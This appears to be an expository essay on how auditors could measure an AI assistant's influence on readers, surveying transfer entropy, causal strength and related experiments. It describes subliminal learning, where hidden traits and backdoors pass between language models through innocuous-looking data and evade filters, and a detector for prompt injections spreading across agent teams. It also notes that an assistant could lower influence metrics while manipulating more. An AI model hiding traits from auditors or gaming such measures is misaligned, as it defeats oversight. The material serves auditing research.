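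Adding more agents would not let an experiment prove noninterference. Tschantz and colleagues point out that it would have to cover every measure of difference and every sequence of inputs, of which there are infinitely many. The alternative is to build a theory of how the system works and prove noninterference within it, as the seL4 team did with full access to the code. A regulator outside the company can therefore use experiments to catch a breach but not to certify compliance. Experiments are still quite useful for enforcing a ban on influence, provided nobody treats "no significant effect" as proof of compliance.

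### How much influence

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. With enough agents, even a trivial difference in ads becomes highly statistically significant. A ban that allows small effects therefore also needs a measure of effect size.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure for firms that run digital platforms. Let U be the people who use the platform, F the set of actions open to the firm, z(u) the data that describe person u at present, and z_f(u) what those data would be if the firm took action f. Performative power is

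P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over u in U

where dist is any suitable measure of distance and E averages over chance. In words, it is the largest average change that the firm could cause. ("Sup" is the maximum, or the value approached if no action quite reaches it.)

For the morning messages, F could be the set of messages the assistant might send instead of today's, and the distance could be 1 if a reader's opinion changes and 0 if it doesn't. P is then the largest share of readers whose opinion another message would change. For the contrary reader from the opening section, whose opinion flips with every change of message, P is 1.

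No experiment can measure this directly, because the same reader can't respond to both messages at the same time. An experimenter can compare the share of readers in favour under each message, but opposite changes cancel out. If a message wins over three readers in ten and puts off another three, six have changed their minds but the share in favour does not change. The difference in shares is therefore only a lower bound on P, and for the contrary reader the bound is 0.

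Hardt and colleagues also limit how much a firm could gain from steering people. If a firm takes into account how its predictions change people's behaviour, its average prediction error can be at most 4LP lower than if it only fits its predictions to existing data, where L is the fastest rate at which the error can change as the data change. Everitt and colleagues' share-price predictor therefore has little to gain from moving the price if its answers can hardly move it. But guaranteeing that the gain is small requires an upper bound on P, and experiments provide lower bounds.

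Lower bounds are easy to obtain because the effect of any single action provides one. Hardt and colleagues took one from an existing study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second position to the first brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing, an increase of 21%. To apply such a figure to a whole population, they assume that what one viewer sees does not affect what another viewer does. They call this assumption "no interference", but Goguen and Meseguer use "interference" in a different sense.

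Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, obtained a bound by experimenting on real people. Their case was the European Commission's action against Google. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The Commission needed to know how far the arrangement of a page can redirect traffic.

The team wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly chose to leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or remove some of the ads and shopping boxes. It never added or altered content, and the process took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. The team analyzed 45,625 of the 56,971 clicks that 85 participants made during their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024.

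On the original Google page, the top result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved that result down one place, its share fell to 24%, a 44% drop in traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its traffic by more than half. On pages where Google displays shopping boxes, the lower position and the presence of ads and boxes together reduced its traffic by 66%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then consider a hypothetical rival website that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. If rearranging the page reduces the site's clicks from those top positions by 0.8 × 66% ≈ 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

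The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. Only about 1% of the clicks were on Bing, too few for a precise estimate for that search engine. The analysis also assumes that seeing a rearranged page does not change how someone searches later. That is plausible for small changes, but according to the Commission's case file, a Bing experiment with larger changes had to stop after a week because the results had become so much worse.

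The search experiment comes closer than AdFisher to testing a ban on influencing people, because it measures how people respond to a system rather than how a system responds to people. It also needed no cooperation from Google. An auditor could use a similar extension to vary an assistant's messages and see what readers do next. Opinions would be harder to measure than clicks, because they form over months and one message affects how a reader takes the next. The search experiment had to assume there were no such carryover effects.

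### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Experiments can also reveal a channel that nobody would find by reading the data passing through it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student language model acquires a trait from a teacher model by training on data with no apparent connection to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure with two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4b. The researchers give one copy of the model, the teacher, a trait by instructing it, for example, to love cats, and have it produce sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait, then fine-tune (further train) a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the teacher's responses. They ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it gives the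 teacher's answer.

Students trained only on these numbers often come to share the teacher's preference. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and a student may go beyond naming cats and write things like "Purrfect!" Later work reviewed in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) can also pass between models this way.

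Unlike Google's auditor, the researchers can start every student from an identical copy, vary only the teacher's instruction and compare the results. If the students then differ systematically, the numbers must contain information about the teacher's trait, because nothing else that depended on the trait reached the students. A filter for references to cats does not remove that information.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* states that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model, the trained model from which both were made. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says only that the effect is most consistent when they do. An auditor who tested the numbers on an unrelated student might therefore see no change and clear them, even though the choice of student does not alter how much information the numbers hold about the trait. *Cross-Trait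 Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show either the teacher's trait or a related one, so an auditor who asks only about cats could also miss a change.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The experiments on Qwen and Gemma described above used LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's hard to tell whether the results for its models depend on LoRA. If LoRA is responsible, the same numbers could pass on a preference under one training method but be harmless under another.

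*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies a student's acquired trait by checking which words the student's LoRA update favours. Researchers with access to the student's weights may therefore not need to compare students. The method requires the base model but not the teacher's data, so it could be used on a model whose training data nobody kept.

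## Twitter users and coupled time series: transfer entropy

The experiments on Google's ads needed someone who could set the inputs. An auditor who arrives later may have only a log of what the assistant sent each morning and what the reader posted each evening. But the log also records the order of events, which the frequencies in the opening section left out. If Monday's message helps predict Tuesday's opinion, but Monday's opinion doesn't help predict Tuesday's message, the auditor would naturally conclude that the message influences the opinion.

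Transfer entropy turns this idea into a number. Schreiber started from an equation that holds if the past of X makes no difference to the next value of Y:

P(yₜ₊₁ | y⁽ᵏ⁾) = P(yₜ₊₁ | y⁽ᵏ⁾, x⁽ˡ⁾)

Here y⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the last k values of Y, and x⁽ˡ⁾ for the last l values of X. Transfer entropy is the relative entropy between the two sides, averaged over all histories:

T(X→Y) = Σ P(yₜ₊₁, y⁽ᵏ⁾, x⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [P(yₜ₊₁ | y⁽ᵏ⁾, x⁽ˡ⁾) / P(yₜ₊₁ | y⁽ᵏ⁾)]

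The transfer entropy from X to Y, written T(X→Y), is the conditional mutual information between Y's next value and X's past, given Y's own past. For example, suppose X is a new fair coin flip every day and Y repeats it a day later. Y's own past doesn't help predict its next value, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding X's past reduces that to 0, so T(X→Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Nothing predicts X's next flip, so T(Y→X) = 0.

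In Granger causality, a test from economics that predates transfer entropy, X "causes" Y if adding X's past to a linear prediction of Y reduces the error. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes transfer entropy as a nonlinear version of this test, and Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in 2009 that the two are equivalent for Gaussian variables. Any doubt about whether Granger's test finds causes therefore also applies to transfer entropy.

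Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated row of 100 units, each reacting only to itself and its neighbour on one side. In the direction where no influence was possible, transfer entropy stayed at zero, within error, however strongly the units reacted to their neighbours. He also applied it to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient and found more transfer from heart to breath than the reverse, though he noted that both might be responding to an outside trigger.

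### Who influences whom on Twitter

In *Information Transfer in Social Media*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011) used transfer entropy to look for influential Twitter users. Their data covered three weeks in autumn 2010 and contained about 3.5 million tweets with web links, posted by 800,000 users. They kept only users who had tweeted at least ten links and ignored what the tweets said. For each pair in which one user followed the other, they tested whether the timing of one user's tweets helped predict the timing of the other's.

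Estimating transfer entropy takes a lot of data, because each added interval of past activity doubles the number of possible histories. Ver Steeg and Galstyan used three intervals: the last ten minutes, the two hours before that and the 24 hours before that. A user either tweeted or did not tweet in each, which gives 2³ = 8 histories. In simulations with known influences, the method could recover a whole network given enough data or strong enough influences. But when they discarded part of the simulated activity, as happens when researchers get only a sample of tweets, the scores fell drastically.

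On the real data, the scores correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of links that one user tweeted first and the follower tweeted later. However, the calculation had used no information about which links people shared.

The 20 highest-scoring pairs were all promotional accounts. The top two accounts posted identical messages within seconds of each other, as they would if a single program ran both, in which case neither influenced the other. The comparison between the rapper Soulja Boy and Marina Silva, then a candidate for president of Brazil, is more encouraging. He had six times as many followers, but their total outgoing scores were almost the same. Her activity predicted each follower's behaviour better than his did.

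Silva's account also had high transfer entropy to and from a Brazilian news service, though neither retweeted or mentioned the other. Ver Steeg and Galstyan attribute the high transfer entropy to the upcoming debates and election, which influenced both accounts.

### A common cause that arrives at two speeds

A one-sided score is not safe evidence of influence, because a common cause can produce one. The common cause produced scores in both directions for Silva and the news service, but this does not always happen. In the morning messages example, suppose the news N is a fresh coin flip each day. The assistant reports it at once, so Aₜ = Nₜ. The reader never opens the message but hears the news from a colleague a day later, so Vₜ₊₁ = Nₜ.

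The reader's past opinions don't help predict tomorrow's, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Today's message removes all of it. T(A→V) is therefore 1 bit, the most it can be for a binary opinion, and T(V→A) is 0. Yet overwriting the message would not change tomorrow's opinion.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics*, came across what may be a real case. This time they used the text of the tweets, which they converted into lists of topic weights. One account had a score of 0.24 nats towards another and only 0.01 in return. The two accounts had posted about the same story in 228 of 288 exchanges, always in the same order, with no retweets or mentions. The second account might have been copying the first. But both might also have been copying the same news site, one of them sooner, and the tweets alone cannot settle which. For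 this reason Ver Steeg and Galstyan prefer to call their scores a measure of predictability. (The scores did carry some social information: among 38 users who often talked to each other, a pair with a mention outscored a pair without one about 65% of the time.)

When the common cause is known, Schreiber's remedy is to condition on it as well. The result is conditional transfer entropy:

T(A→V | N) = I(Vₜ₊₁ ; past of A | past of V, past of N)

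For the reader with the colleague, this is correctly 0. But as in the static example, it is also 0 for a reader who believes every message and adopts it a day later, because the two readers leave identical logs.

In social networks, the common cause is often unrecorded. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas argued in 2011 that observational data alone cannot generally separate contagion, in which people pick up behaviour from their friends, from homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people. Suppose two people follow each other because they share a hidden interest in politics. Each person's past behaviour reveals that interest only imperfectly, so their friend's past behaviour is further evidence of it and helps predict what they do next.

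A small calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose two friends are either both interested in politics or both uninterested, with equal probability. Each day, each friend independently posts about politics with probability ¾ if interested and ¼ if not. Someone who posted about politics yesterday will do so today with probability 62.5%. If the friend also did so yesterday, the probability is 70%. With one day of history, transfer entropy is about 0.03 bits in each direction, although neither reads the other's posts. A longer history of the person's own posts would reduce this figure, but only if the hidden interest stays constant. Ver Steeg and Galstyan's first study is vulnerable to this problem because it scored only pairs in which one user had chosen to follow the other.

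### Influence that the logs hide

Transfer entropy can also be zero when influence is strong. Suppose each message repeats the opinion the reader held the day before, and the reader adopts the previous day's message: Aₜ = Vₜ₋₁ and Vₜ = Aₜ₋₁. One coin flip sets both the first message and the first opinion. Ay and Polani devised this loop; here its two series are the morning messages and the reader's opinions.

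Every message and every opinion then has the same value forever. The reader's past opinions predict the next one perfectly, so the messages add nothing to the prediction, and transfer entropy is 0 in both directions. But if someone overwrote a single message, the next day's opinion would flip.

Janzing and colleagues admit that the example is a little unfair, since no amount of observation could distinguish the loop from two series that never interact. They therefore add errors, so that each copy is wrong with probability ε. Now the log does contain evidence of influence. The opinion differs from the previous message with probability ε, and from the opinion two days earlier with probability 2ε(1−ε), the chance that exactly one of the two copies in between went wrong. Writing h(p) for the entropy of an event with probability p,

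T(A→V) = h(2ε(1−ε)) − h(ε)

Transfer entropy falls from 0.21 bits to 0.06 bits when the error rate drops from one in ten to one in a hundred, even though the reader now follows the messages more faithfully. The mutual information between a message and the next day's opinion rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits, and Janzing and colleagues' own measure, causal strength, also rises. Transfer entropy would therefore make a poor training penalty here, because an assistant could lower it by mirroring the reader more exactly, which would increase its influence.

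James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, give two further examples, both based on XOR. In one, X is a fresh coin flip at every step, and

Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁

Y's past alone doesn't help predict Y, but Y's past and X's past together predict it with certainty, so T(X→Y) = 1 bit. The same is true starting from X's past, which doesn't help alone but removes the whole bit of uncertainty once Y's past is added. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to neither series alone, and that transfer entropy wrongly attributes it to X. They count something as information flow from X to Y only if its cause lies solely in X's past.

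Whether this is an error depends on what the measure is used for. Someone enforcing a ban on influence would be right to treat 1 bit as a warning, because changing X always changes the next value of Y.

Their other example is more worrying for an auditor. X and Y are now separate coin flips, and a third series combines them:

Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁

Here T(X→Z) = T(Y→Z) = 0, although X and Y together determine Z completely. This is the contrary reader from the opening section, with the message as X, the news as Y and a day's delay. An auditor with only a log of messages and opinions would find no influence, however long the log was. Conditional transfer entropy does detect the influence, since it is 1 bit from X to Z given Y and 1 bit from Y to Z given X. These can't be separate contributions, because they add up to 2 bits and Z contains only 1.

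The auditor also has to know which other series to condition on. If 20 of them might affect the reader, there are 2²⁰ sets to try, or about a million. Scoring only pairs avoids this search, but Wollstadt notes in a dissertation on estimating transfer entropy that pairwise scores in a larger system can produce spurious links.

### Shared, unique and synergistic information

James and colleagues trace these problems to conditioning, which can add information as well as remove it. *Partial information decomposition* makes this explicit. It splits what two sources, X₁ and X₂, tell us about a target Y into four parts: redundant information R, which either source provides; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one source provides; and synergistic information S, which appears only when one has both sources. Then

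I(X₁,X₂ ; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁ ; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₁ ; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S

and likewise for X₂. Conditioning on X₂ removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic part. If X₁ is the past of one series and X₂ is the target's own past, transfer entropy is U₁ + S. In the copy loop, the reader's past and the assistant's past hold the same bit, so everything is redundant and transfer entropy is 0. In the XOR examples, everything is synergistic.

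Using U₁ alone as the measure of flow requires an extra definition, because there are four unknowns and the data supply only three independent numbers, the information from each source and from both together. Researchers disagree about which definition to add. One common choice sets R equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). If X₁ and X₂ are separate coin flips and Y records both, most people would say that each source provides 1 unique bit, but this definition gives 1 redundant bit, 1 synergistic bit and no unique information.

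Even an agreed definition would not help much with a ban. The unique information is 0 in the copy loop and in both XOR examples, even though changing one series changes another in all three.

The size of a transfer entropy can also mislead when the variables are continuous. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) prove that if V's next value is an exact function of U and V, transfer entropy from U is infinite whenever V alone leaves a continuous range of next values possible. It is infinite both when the next value is the fractional part of u + v and when it is the fractional part of 100(u + v). Yet knowing u and v to two decimal places lets us predict the next value fairly well in the first case and not at all in the second. Estimates from real data are finite only because samples are finite. Bian and Bollt suggest rounding the values to a grid and comparing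 systems on the same grid.

### Conversations and teams of agents

Transfer entropy can be applied to whole sentences using language models. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a small language model to estimate how likely one speaker's words are, given the conversation so far. It then repeats the estimate while blocking the model's access to the other speaker's earlier messages, but only when the model processes the words being scored. The average gain from access, in bits per token (a word or part of a word), is the *semantic transfer entropy*.

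They tested it on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. Transfer from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, against 0.05 in the other direction, and was the larger of the two in 98% of the conversations. In 133 counselling sessions, transfer from therapist to client was about twice as high in sessions that experts had rated low in quality (1.62 against 0.76), which is consistent with a style of therapy in which the therapist is meant to follow the client's lead. In 3,000 artificial conversations, speakers instructed to think flexibly had slightly higher scores than rigid ones (0.52 against 0.46).

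This measure is close to what an auditor of the morning messages would want, but it captures how well one person's words predict another's reply, not whether anyone's opinion changed. A question such as "Would you like to donate?" makes the next few words easy to guess whatever the listener thinks. Goodall and colleagues found lower scores when persuaders told personal stories, but warn that this does not mean the stories failed to persuade. They also state that the scores can be read as causal only if there are no hidden common causes and the conversation's statistics do not change over time.

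*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional transfer entropy to protect teams of language-model agents, in which an attacker who plants an instruction in one agent may corrupt the rest. After every turn, it estimates how much each agent's activity helps to explain another's, given the second agent's own history. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tool use and runtime behaviour such as delays and errors, and raises an alarm when the resulting network of influences grows stronger and more tightly connected.

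The team tested the system on 2,908 runs across four agent frameworks. In one of them, AutoGen, it detected 87% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the best competing method that could work during a run detected 65%. The system added less than 1% to the running time. Conditioning on history helped it detect attacks. Averaged over all the tests, the full system detected 79% of attacks, while a version based on plain mutual information, which doesn't condition on history, detected 60%.

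Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that by "causal influence" they mean directed predictive dependence, and that CASPIAN makes no interventions. An alarm can still work well, since it only has to distinguish runs under attack from ordinary ones. The definition matters more when CASPIAN identifies the agent where the attack began. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that conditioning on an agent's history reduces false links from shared prompts. That may be true of a prompt both agents saw long ago, but the example of the reader and the colleague shows that it doesn't help when the shared input is new. If two agents read the same poisoned web page one turn apart, the first to read it could look like the source. In tests, CASPIAN identified the correct origin in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the framework and benchmark.

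### When both series drift

Finite samples produce positive transfer entropies by chance, so researchers need a significance test. They usually run a permutation test like the one on browsers, but shuffle the source series in time instead of group labels. The browsers were exchangeable because they had been randomly assigned to groups, a justification that doesn't carry over to the time points in a series.

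Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) show how badly this can go wrong in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play two games and compared agents from separate runs that had never interacted, so the true influence was zero. At a 5% significance level, the usual test falsely detected influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other.

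All the agents acted largely at random at first, and less so as training went on. One agent's recent actions therefore partly indicate how far training has progressed, which helps predict what any other agent will do. Shuffling removes this information along with any real influence, so the real data always stand out from the shuffled data. Papadopoulos and Psannis got the same result without agents or learning, using two artificial random series that each had a trend. A reader's opinions and an assistant's messages could easily both drift over an election campaign.

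They compared several remedies by how often each gave a false alarm:

| Remedy | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shifting the source in time instead of shuffling it | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discarding the early part of training | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Conditioning on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffling only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

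Shuffling within blocks keeps the trend in the shuffled data, so the comparison is fair. In the social dilemma, it also detected 82.5% of the artificial influences that the researchers inserted at one strength, while conditioning on time detected 58%. But it missed more of the influence that built up slowly, because shuffling within a block leaves that influence in place. When four learning agents played the social dilemma instead of one, no remedy kept false alarms down to 5%.

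### A screen for where to experiment

Transfer entropy still has uses. James and colleagues accept it as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, and object only to calling that a flow. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) interprets it as information transfer only when the source is already known to affect the target. An auditor sometimes knows this, for example that a reader does open the messages, and can then use transfer entropy to decide where to look first.

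Suppose an auditor has logs for 10,000 readers but can run experiments on only 100. Ranking the readers by transfer entropy takes very little work compared with the experiments, and a false alarm wastes one experiment. Missing real influence is more serious, so the auditor should pick some of the 100 at random from readers with low scores.

We can also use transfer entropy in the experiment itself. If a coin flip decides each day's message, as random draws decided the browsers' gender settings, the reader's past cannot predict the message either. The table shows the results for the examples above, and its last column also conditions on the news.

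| How the opinion arises | Does setting A change V? | T(A→V) from the log | With random messages | With random messages, given N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V copies the news a day late | no | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| V copies A, and A copies V | yes | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| V is yesterday's A XOR yesterday's V | yes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| V is yesterday's A XOR yesterday's N | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Randomising the messages corrects the false alarm in the first row and reveals the influence in the copy loop. The auditor must also condition on the news to detect the influence on the contrary reader in the last row.

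## Cutting one arrow in a causal diagram: causal strength

Random messages corrected transfer entropy's mistakes because they broke the link between each message and its causes. Two other measures include such a break in their definitions. An auditor who has a causal diagram and knows how each variable responds to its direct causes can calculate what would happen if someone chose the messages at random or cut the connection between message and reader. The size of the resulting change is the measured influence.

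### Mutual information under intervention

Ay and Polani start from the formula for mutual information and replace every "given that A was a" with "after setting A to a". Their *information flow* from A to V is

I(A→V) = Σ P(a) P(v | do(A=a)) log₂ [P(v | do(A=a)) / Σ P(a′) P(v | do(A=a′))]

where the outer sum runs over a and v and the inner one over a′. This is the mutual information that message and opinion would share if a random draw chose the message, with each message as common as it is now. It is 0 for the reader who ignores the messages and copies the radio, and 1 bit for the reader who believes every message.

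For the contrary reader, whose opinion is A XOR N, the flow is 0 if A and N are separate coin flips, because the message's effects cancel out when averaged over the news. Ay and Polani also define a version in which someone sets other variables first. Setting the news first makes the flow to the contrary reader 1 bit. But this version fails for an assistant that copies the news, because setting the news also fixes the message, and a fixed message carries no information. The flow to the reader who believes every message then drops from 1 bit to 0. An auditor would have to know what kind of reader to expect before choosing a version.

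### Cutting the wire

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the connection instead of the variable. They picture each arrow as a wire between two devices. After someone cuts the wire from A to V, the loose end at V still needs an input, so they feed it random values that occur as often as A's values do but are independent of everything else. If the diagram has arrows from N to A, from N to V and from A to V, the distribution after the cut is

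P_cut(n,a,v) = P(n,a) Σ P(a′) P(v|n,a′), summed over a′

The *causal strength* of the arrow is the relative entropy between the distributions before and after the cut:

C(A→V) = D(P‖P_cut) = Σ P(n,a,v) log₂ [P(v|n,a) / Σ P(a′) P(v|n,a′)]

The paper's example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also request it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection amounts to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's age or whether they requested one. For the morning messages, it amounts to delivering a year's messages in random order.

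The definition satisfies five postulates, although Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, one can erase those arrows and the remaining diagram is still compatible with the data.
- If the whole diagram is a single arrow from X to Y, its strength is I(X;Y).
- The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and how often each combination of those causes occurs.
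- The strength of an arrow from X to Y is at least the conditional mutual information of X and Y, given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Information flow violates the first postulate for the contrary reader. The flow from message to opinion is 0, but the two depend on each other once the news is known, so a diagram without the arrow from message to opinion would contradict the data.

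Janzing and colleagues also prove that causal strength equals conditional mutual information plus a correction:

C(A→V) = I(A;V|N) + D(P(V|N)‖P_cut(V|N))

The correction is zero if the message and the news are independent. If the message copies the news, the conditional mutual information is zero, so the causal strength equals the correction.

### The numbers on small diagrams

Suppose the message and the opinion both copy the news and no arrow joins them. Their mutual information is 1 bit, but the causal strength is 0 because there is no arrow to cut.

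If the message A copies the news N and the opinion V copies the message, then N, A and V are all 0 or all 1, each with probability ½. After the arrow from A to V is cut, N and A still agree, but V is a separate coin flip, which gives four combinations with probability ¼ each. The strength of the arrow is ½ log₂(½ / ¼) + ½ log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit, although I(A;V|N) is 0.

For the contrary reader with separate coins, four combinations of news, message and opinion have probability ¼ each before the cut. Cutting the arrow from the message makes the opinion a separate coin flip, so all eight combinations have probability ⅛ and the strength is log₂(¼ / ⅛) = 1 bit. Cutting the arrow from the news also gives 1 bit. Cutting both arrows leaves the same eight equally likely combinations, so their joint strength is 1 bit, although their separate strengths add up to 2 bits.

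| How the values arise | I(A;V) | I(A;V given N) | Information flow | Flow with N set | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and V both copy N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copies N, V copies A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| V is A XOR N, with A and N separate coins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| V is A XOR N, and A copies N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A is always 1, V copies A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row combines the contrary reader with an assistant that copies the news. The message and the news always agree, so this reader opposes the tax every day. A log would show no change in opinion, and the other four measures are 0. Yet cutting the message's arrow would turn the opinion into a coin flip, so causal strength is 1 bit.

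The strengths of individual arrows can also add up to less than the strength of those arrows together. Janzing and colleagues use the example of an error-correcting code, which sends several copies of a bit and decodes them by majority vote. Suppose the assistant sends the same message through three apps and the reader adopts the majority view. Cutting one app's arrow changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority. Cutting two gives 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. An auditor who tested one app at a time would therefore find no influence through any of them.

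If one coin flip decides a message to n readers who all believe it, the total strength is n bits, because the strengths of arrows into different targets add up. An assistant with more readers would therefore have more difficulty meeting a fixed cap on total strength. A regulator may want this effect, but should be aware of it when setting the cap.

### An assistant that never changes its message

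The table's last row is the serious problem for a ban. It follows from a short derivation from the formula, not from anything Janzing and colleagues tested. The sum in the denominator includes the message that the assistant actually sent, so it is at least P(a) P(v|n,a). The ratio is therefore at most 1/P(a), and averaging its logarithm gives

C(A→V) ≤ Σ P(a) log₂ [1 / P(a)] = H(A)

Like causal strength, mutual information and information flow cannot exceed the entropy of the messages. If an assistant always sends the same message, that entropy is 0, so all three measures are 0 no matter how strongly the message influences the reader. Shuffling a year of identical messages leaves the sequence unchanged.

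Suppose a reader would be undecided about a tax without the assistant but adopts any view it expresses. If the assistant chooses its view each day by coin flip, the causal strength is 1 bit. If it favours the tax on 99 days out of 100, the strength is 0.08 bits, and if it favours the tax every day, the strength is 0. Most people would consider the last assistant the worst propagandist of the three. A developer who used causal strength as a training penalty would therefore reward the assistant for always pushing in the same direction. Varying the wording would not raise the causal strength if every version persuaded the reader, because the reader's opinion would not depend on the wording.

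Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019) come close to this limit with a lottery example in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Winners spend far more than other people, but so few people win that the entropy of winning is almost zero, and so is the mutual information between winning and spending. They conclude that information measures describe the effect of the lottery on spending, while statistical measures, such as the difference in average spending between winners and others, describe the effect of winning.

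They therefore define an effect for each specific value:

D(P(V | do(A=a)) ‖ Σ P(a′) P(V | do(A=a′)))

This measure compares the reader's opinion after message a with the opinion after a message drawn at the usual frequencies. Its average over all messages is Ay and Polani's information flow. If an assistant opposes the tax on 99 days out of 100 and favours it on one, and the reader believes everything it says, the average is only 0.08 bits, but the one unusual message has an effect of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (Schamberg and Coleman, 2018) makes a similar change for time series, because averaging can hide rare but influential events.

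An auditor could use these specific effects to find an occasional manipulation. They don't help with an assistant that always sends the same message, because that message can only be compared with itself and the effect is again 0.

### Possible influence, or a chosen default

One remedy is to use *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information the assistant could produce by changing how often it sends each message, while the reader responds to each message as before. For the reader who believes everything, channel capacity is 1 bit even if the assistant always sends the same message.

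But capacity also counts influence that nobody uses. An assistant that could argue about the tax but sends only the weather forecast has the same capacity as one that argues about it every morning, if both can send the same messages to the same reader. Training an assistant to behave better would not reduce its capacity unless it removed some of the messages the assistant can send. Janzing and colleagues distinguish *factual* influence, which mutual information measures in the simplest diagram, from *potential* influence, which capacity measures. They prefer to measure factual influence, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. A ban on what an assistant does requires a measure of factual influence, but a limit on what it could do requires a measure of potential influence, such as empowerment, the capacity from an agent's actions to its future state.

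The auditor can't avoid the choice by looking for a neutral mix of messages. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015), a philosophy of biology paper, shows that an information measure of how specifically a cause determines its effect is well defined only once someone supplies a probability distribution over the cause's states.

The other remedy is to compare the message with a fixed default, such as silence:

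D(P(V | do(A=a)) ‖ P(V | do(A=default)))

Suppose the reader is certain to favour the tax after the assistant's usual message. The result then depends on how likely the reader would be to favour the tax after the default:

| Default | Chance of favouring the tax | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| The usual message itself | 100% | 0 bits |
| A balanced summary | 80% | 0.32 bits |
| Silence | 50% | 1 bit |
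| An article against the tax | 10% | 3.3 bits |

This detects the assistant that never varies, unless someone chooses its usual message as the default. But the assistant behaves the same way in all four rows, and a developer could make it pass or fail the audit by choosing the default. Silence may seem a natural default for a daily message, but the choice is less obvious for a search engine, which has to put some result first. Developers who train a recommender against a default policy also have to choose that default.

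*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the causal impact of an action always depends on the alternatives it is compared with. If a train is late because it waited for another late train, whether it is to blame depends on whether leaving on time was an acceptable option. Whoever writes a ban on influence therefore has to specify the acceptable alternative.

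### What the auditor has to know

Measuring causal strength requires a correct diagram that includes every common cause. If the assistant and the reader both follow a news site the auditor doesn't know about, the auditor may draw a single arrow from message to opinion. The second postulate then makes the strength equal to the mutual information between message and opinion, which can be 1 bit even if the reader never opens a message.

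The auditor also has to know how the reader responds to combinations of messages that never occur. Ay and Polani give two examples that fit the morning messages. In both, the assistant and the radio copy the news, so they always agree. One reader believes the assistant whatever the radio reports. The other believes the assistant when the radio agrees and otherwise flips a coin. The logs are identical for both readers. But when the radio's report is set by intervention, the information flow from the assistant is 1 bit to the first reader and 0.31 bits to the second. The causal strengths are 1 bit and 0.42 bits. Only an experiment that makes the assistant and the radio disagree could distinguish the readers.

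Estimates of causal strength can be inaccurate even when the diagram is right. Janzing and colleagues fit equations to simulated data, shuffle the source's values to imitate cutting the arrow, and compare the results with the original data. Their software covers only linear equations, and with 1,000 samples they still found significant bias for some arrows. In a linear version of the copy loop, the errors became large as the copying became nearly perfect.

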